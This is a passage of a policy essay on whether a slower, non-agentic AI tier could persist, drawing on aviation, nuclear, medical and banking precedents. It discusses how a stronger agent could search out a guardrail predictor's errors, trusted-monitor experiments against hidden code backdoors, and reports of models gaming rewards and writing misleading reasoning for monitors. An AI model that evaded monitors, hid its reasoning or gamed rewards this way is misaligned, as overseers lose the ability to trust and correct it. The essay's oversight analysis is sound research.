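Yoshua Bengio would first use a predictor as a guardrail on existing AI agents. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said this could fail because every neural network makes mistakes, and an agent much smarter than the predictor could find actions that the predictor wrongly approves, the way people find jailbreaks.

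Suppose the predictor wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. An agent that proposes one harmful action at random gets it approved 0.1% of the time. An agent that can try 1,000 variants succeeds with probability

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Stopping the agent after its first rejection prevents this only if the agent has to submit a variant to find out whether the predictor will approve it. If it can work that out in advance, it submits only a variant that passes, and nobody sees a rejection. A frozen predictor is especially vulnerable because its mistakes stay the same. Publishing its weights would protect users against losing the model, but would also let anyone search for its mistakes in private.

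Bengio suggests that the predictor also estimate how reliable its own answer is, so that the software can reject any action when the predictor's confidence is low. This helps if the predictor's confidence is low where it is likely to be wrong, but an action that it wrongly approves with high confidence would still pass. Bengio eventually intends to build the agent from the predictor itself, which would leave no separate, smarter system to search for the predictor's errors.

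An experiment in *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a weaker model can usefully check a stronger one. GPT-4 wrote programs and tried to hide backdoors in some of them. GPT-3.5, which was weaker but trusted, rated how suspicious each program looked, and people inspected the most suspicious ones. This worked better than simpler arrangements because GPT-3.5 only had to direct human attention.

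*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tested weaker overseers against stronger opponents in four games, measuring ability with chess-style Elo ratings. When the opponent was 400 points stronger, enough to win about ten chess games for each one it lost, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time at judging debates, 14% in a game of deception, and about 10% both in a war game and at finding backdoors in code. A fixed checker therefore becomes less useful as the agents it checks improve, and sooner for some tasks than for others.

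### A second opinion

People could also ask the slower model to review a stronger model's advice. That helps only if the two make different mistakes, but language models often fail on the same questions, like the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-choice question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

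If two models were each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions and they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. But if the second model were wrong 40% of the time when the first was, and they gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they would share a wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4% of questions, about seven times as many. A user who treated agreement as confirmation would be badly overconfident.

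A larger lag also makes the slower model's disagreements less useful. Assume that the two models' errors are independent and that the stronger model is right 95% of the time. If the slower model is right 90% of the time, it will be the correct one in about 32% of the cases where exactly one is right, which is often enough to justify looking further. If it is right only 70% of the time, the figure falls to 11%, and a busy user will soon ignore its objections.

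A model without outcome-based training might be a better reviewer than its accuracy suggests. It was trained on much the same text as the stronger model, so it probably makes many of the same factual errors. But it was never rewarded for passing tests, so it may be less likely to share that model's habit of cheating on them. It would then be more useful for checking whether a program does what the user wanted than for checking a date or a formula.

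## What would keep users on the slower model

Users of the slower tier would know that they could easily switch to a stronger model. Airlines, reactor operators and space agencies also know that faster equipment exists, but several constraints keep them from installing it. Most of those constraints are weak or missing in AI.

### What holds older technology in place

All airlines may fly only aircraft whose design a regulator has approved. When regulators ordered A320 operators back to the previous flight control software in November 2025, no operator could win passengers from the others by keeping the newer version.

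Nuclear operators also pay for accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large American reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

Aircraft makers and space agencies understand what they buy. Relatively few companies develop aircraft systems, as Rushby notes, and the buyers know these companies well enough to judge their evidence. The buyers also bear much of the loss from a bad choice. If the main computers on Perseverance failed, NASA would lose a rover that cost it about $2.7 billion.

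Medicine is more mixed, because patients suffer the harm and few can judge a device. American law partly makes up for this by rewarding manufacturers that meet a stricter standard of proof. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a device that went through premarket approval. Manufacturers don't get the same protection for devices cleared by the easier 510(k) route.

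Hardly anyone in these sectors meant to fall behind. NASA has spent 15 years trying to replace its old processors, and nuclear operators lobbied for easier approval of digital controls. They fell behind because proving that new technology is safe is expensive. Aviation could tolerate the lag because, according to Rushby, new generations of aircraft come 10 or 20 years apart, which gave committees time to keep the software standard up to date.

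A law that simply required old technology would therefore have little precedent. There is plenty of precedent for requiring proof of safety, but that requirement would keep users on the slower tier only if models trained without outcome-based reinforcement learning were easier to prove safe. If both kinds of model were equally hard to prove safe, users would wait for the stronger one to be approved and then switch.

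### Why these forces are weak in AI

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The government vets some models before release, but companies choose whether to take part. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, so outsiders cannot inspect the standard or the evidence that a model meets it.

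Other governments require more. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce their risks, though they don't have to wait for approval. China requires companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator, but the review mostly covers what the chatbots may say.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes an agency modelled on the FAA that could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Such an agency would not favour the slower tier unless the tests were harder for models with outcome-based training to pass.

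The harms people fear most from advanced AI, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease, would mostly hit people who didn't choose the model. Suppose a consultancy with $20 million in assets could earn an extra $1 million a year by using a stronger model, and that this adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing other people $50 billion. The expected harm is $5 million a year, so the switch is a net loss for society. But the consultancy can't lose more than its $20 million, so its own expected loss is only $2,000 a year, far less than the $1 million it would gain.

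Compulsory insurance for the full damage would reverse that decision, since the premium would have to be at least $5 million. Insurers would first need to roughly estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability, which nobody can measure. American Banker's *Regulators’ guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that found American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The percentage exaggerates the growth, because there was little to sue over in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

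Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and few of them could judge a safety case for one. A company that uses a model through a provider's software interface can often switch models by changing the name in one line of code. It should then repeat its own tests, but regulators generally don't require this. Easy switching also makes it easy to go back, as A320 operators did, but this helps only if somebody notices a fault.

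### The argument that tools lose to agents

In 2016, long before chatbots, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a policy of building only advisory systems would be unstable. He was answering a proposal to build "tool AI", which works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. His argument has roughly five premises:

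1. People want results more than advice. They use driving directions because they want to arrive.
2. A person who must approve each step becomes a bottleneck as the system improves.
3. A system that can choose its own actions also learns and reasons better, because it can decide what to study, how long to think and what to look up.
4. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose just to answer.
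5. In a competitive market or a war, users of better systems displace the others.

An example illustrates the second premise. Suppose an AI takes nine hours on a job and a person takes one hour to check it. Removing the person cuts the total from 10 hours to 9. If the AI becomes ten times faster, removing the person cuts the total from 1.9 hours to 0.9, making the process more than twice as fast. This makes it more tempting to remove the person, even though checking still takes an hour.

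Gwern adds that the checker may stop being useful. In chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, strong players at first chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007 the players were losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The commercial half of the argument has held up. Gwern's example is YouTube, which switched from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to recommending videos with reinforcement learning. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about today's companies, which build agents because their users want them.

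However, the first two premises matter less for the jobs meant for the slower tier. A patient who asks whether to have an operation still has to decide, and a government that asks for a forecast may want only the forecast. In these jobs, people often need time to discuss the answer, so a faster system that leaves them out has little advantage.

The third premise proves less than it seems to. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside the computation, such as which parts of the input a neural network focuses on. Ordinary language models already do this, and few people consider it dangerous. A developer can also let a program choose which texts a predictor trains on next without giving the predictor any way to act on the world.

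A slower model could contain most of the same knowledge as one trained with reinforcement learning and still be much less useful to customers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that intelligence comes from training a predictor on a great deal of data, and that the industry's other methods are mostly "harnessing" it. But OpenAI's large gains on GDPval came from later training on the same pretrained base.

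The fourth premise is correct about ability, provided the agent has enough experience to learn when doing nothing is best. It does not help with assurance, because an agent that can do everything a tool can do, and more, also has more ways to fail, and someone must produce evidence about each one.

### Who might prefer the tool anyway

Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to continue. The question is whether any group of buyers has a lasting reason to resist it.

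Some buyers value predictability more than ability. UpDoc let a language model talk to diabetes patients but used a fixed algorithm to set the insulin dose, which made the dose easier to check. But these buyers mainly want the dangerous step to be simple, and a stronger model can handle the conversation just as well.

Regulators can also set conditions for AI in their own fields without licensing AI in general. *Beyond AGI*, a United Nations University summary of work by Bengio and others, says the researchers want governments to require non-agentic systems for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and finance. If every hospital had to follow such a rule, none could gain by breaking it. The rule would need a workable test for non-agentic systems, which may be hard to write because a short program can turn a predictor into an agent.

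Professional advisers, unlike most chatbot users, can be penalized for their errors. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Such penalties give lawyers a reason to want accurate answers and to check them, but the most accurate model may well be the newest one.

Liability can force an upgrade. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but in 1932 an appeals court held these tugs' owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A doctor who relied on the older model and missed a diagnosis that a newer one would have caught might one day face the same argument. Approval of the older model for that use would give the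 doctor some protection, which is one more reason the tier needs an approval gate.

### Where users already stay on older models

Many companies choose to keep using a particular version of a model. OpenAI and other providers offer dated versions alongside a general name that always points to a recent one, and software developers can *pin* their product to a dated version. A company that uses a model to sort insurance claims may have spent months adjusting its instructions until 98% of the results were right. A better model might respond differently to the same instructions, so the company has to repeat its tests before switching.

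Drug manufacturers do this more formally. They must show that software controlling production works as intended, and must review and document changes to it. As with medical devices, the cost of each change delays small improvements.

Banks have similar rules for the statistical models they use to set credit limits or detect fraud. From 2011, American regulators expected banks to validate these models, which includes checking that the theory behind a model is sound and comparing its predictions with what happened. A bank that replaces a credit model has to validate the new one, so banks often keep an old model that is adequate.

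Recent changes to US bank guidance weaken the regulatory reason for banks to stay on the slower tier, although banking looks like a natural fit for it. In April 2026 three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies plan to ask banks how they use AI before considering further measures.

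An aviation applicant who wants to use a chip feature that the FAA's multicore guidance leaves out has to make a separate case for it. But banking guidance leaves out language models because they are new, and banks can use them in the meantime. Banks still have general duties to manage their risks, and lenders must give credit applicants specific reasons for a refusal, which discourages lenders from leaving the decision to a model they can't explain.

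There is no good public evidence that any of these users prefer a model because it lacks reinforcement learning. Pinning, validation and change control all favor a model that stays the same, but developers can pin a reasoning model trained with heavy reinforcement learning as easily as an older model.

In 2025, some users demanded GPT-4o back, the closest users have come to insisting on a model from before the reasoning era. But many of them missed its warm manner, which critics linked to flattery. LawZero considers flattery a fault caused by light tuning, so these users' loyalty is a poor argument for the slower tier.

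### The strongest models stay inside the companies

The public already gets AI models that lag behind the most advanced ones. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they sold, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Internal tests had shown these models to be difficult or impossible to control. Some staff wanted to keep future leading models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

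Mills lists reinforcement learning first among the causes, because more capable models get better at gaming their rewards. Her sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. The 2024 essay predicted these dangers.

Even so, this is a precedent for a lag, not for the slower tier. The models on sale also had outcome-based training, and the companies held the others back because of what they could do. The developers chose the lag and could end it as soon as a rival released something stronger. They also benefit from the withheld models while their customers wait, whereas no airline may fly an uncertified aircraft on its own routes. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a model can harm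 people who are not allowed to use it.

A company can still share results from a model it hasn't released when other people can check them. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can examine the proof without access to the model. Advice is harder to share this way because nobody can check it line by line.

Company leaders have begun to argue for a lag as a goal in itself, which almost nobody did in aviation or nuclear power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself, require risk assessments and audits, and place evaluators inside companies. Those evaluators could also confirm that a developer had used no outcome-based training, which outsiders cannot check from a finished model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman,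 calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew.

The voluntary steps so far are small. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it grows about 1.3-fold in six weeks, compared with eightfold in a year.

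A shared limit could also hurt the slower tier, depending on which measure it uses. Pachocki proposes *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. The tier's models would improve mainly by lowering their perplexity, so a cap based only on that measure would restrict them as much as the leading models, and it would not restrict reinforcement learning.

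### The case that a lag would hold

A lag is most likely to last in a few regulated jobs. Suppose the FDA approved a fixed version of a slower model for advising doctors on drug interactions, and 400 hospitals used it. Their rivals would face the same rule. Keeping one model ready would cost about $840,000 a year, as in the earlier example, or $2,100 per hospital before the cost of answering questions, so the tier would not need to win the mass market.

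The slower model would become easier to insure the longer it stayed in use. An insurer can use five years of claims to price cover for a model that has given the same kind of advice throughout, but it can't do this for models that developers replace every year or two. Hospitals might come to prefer the older model because it was the one they could insure.

AI developers might be the best customers because they are few, understand the product, and would suffer directly if their own agents sabotaged their research. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, which makes little sense if the company doesn't trust it. A predictor built differently would provide a more independent check. Wiblin estimated that building one as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power needed, though Bengio thinks a specialised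 monitor would need less.

Developers compete for staff as well as customers. Amodei writes that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rivals take more interest in that practice. If so, a company could gain from keeping a safer tier even if the tier earned little. Bengio expects most companies to adopt a method that is both safe and capable, but a slower tier is less capable.

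### The case that it would collapse

A rule can stop a hospital from installing a stronger model, but it can hardly stop a doctor from consulting one on a phone. Patients can also consult one and bring its answer to their appointments. Pilots can't bypass the flight computer this way. A hospital could keep the official model for years while doctors relied on advice from other models, with no record of that advice and nobody checking it.

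Regulators might also approve models with outcome-based training. The FDA asks how a device performs and how it might fail, and these models could do well on both counts. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated less than the models with lighter training. If regulators accepted results like these, the slower model would lose its one advantage, and hospitals would have to explain why they were still using it.

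Where no rule requires the slower model, competition quickly pushes users off it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a company that refused to deploy a dangerous model would fall out of the race, and that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear helping other countries. By the same reasoning, a law firm or investment fund would lose ground if its rivals had better advice.

Each departure would then make the next one more likely. If 360 of the 400 hospitals left, the other 40 would each have to pay $21,000 a year to keep the same model ready. The provider would have the same reason to retire the model that chip makers had to close their old production lines.
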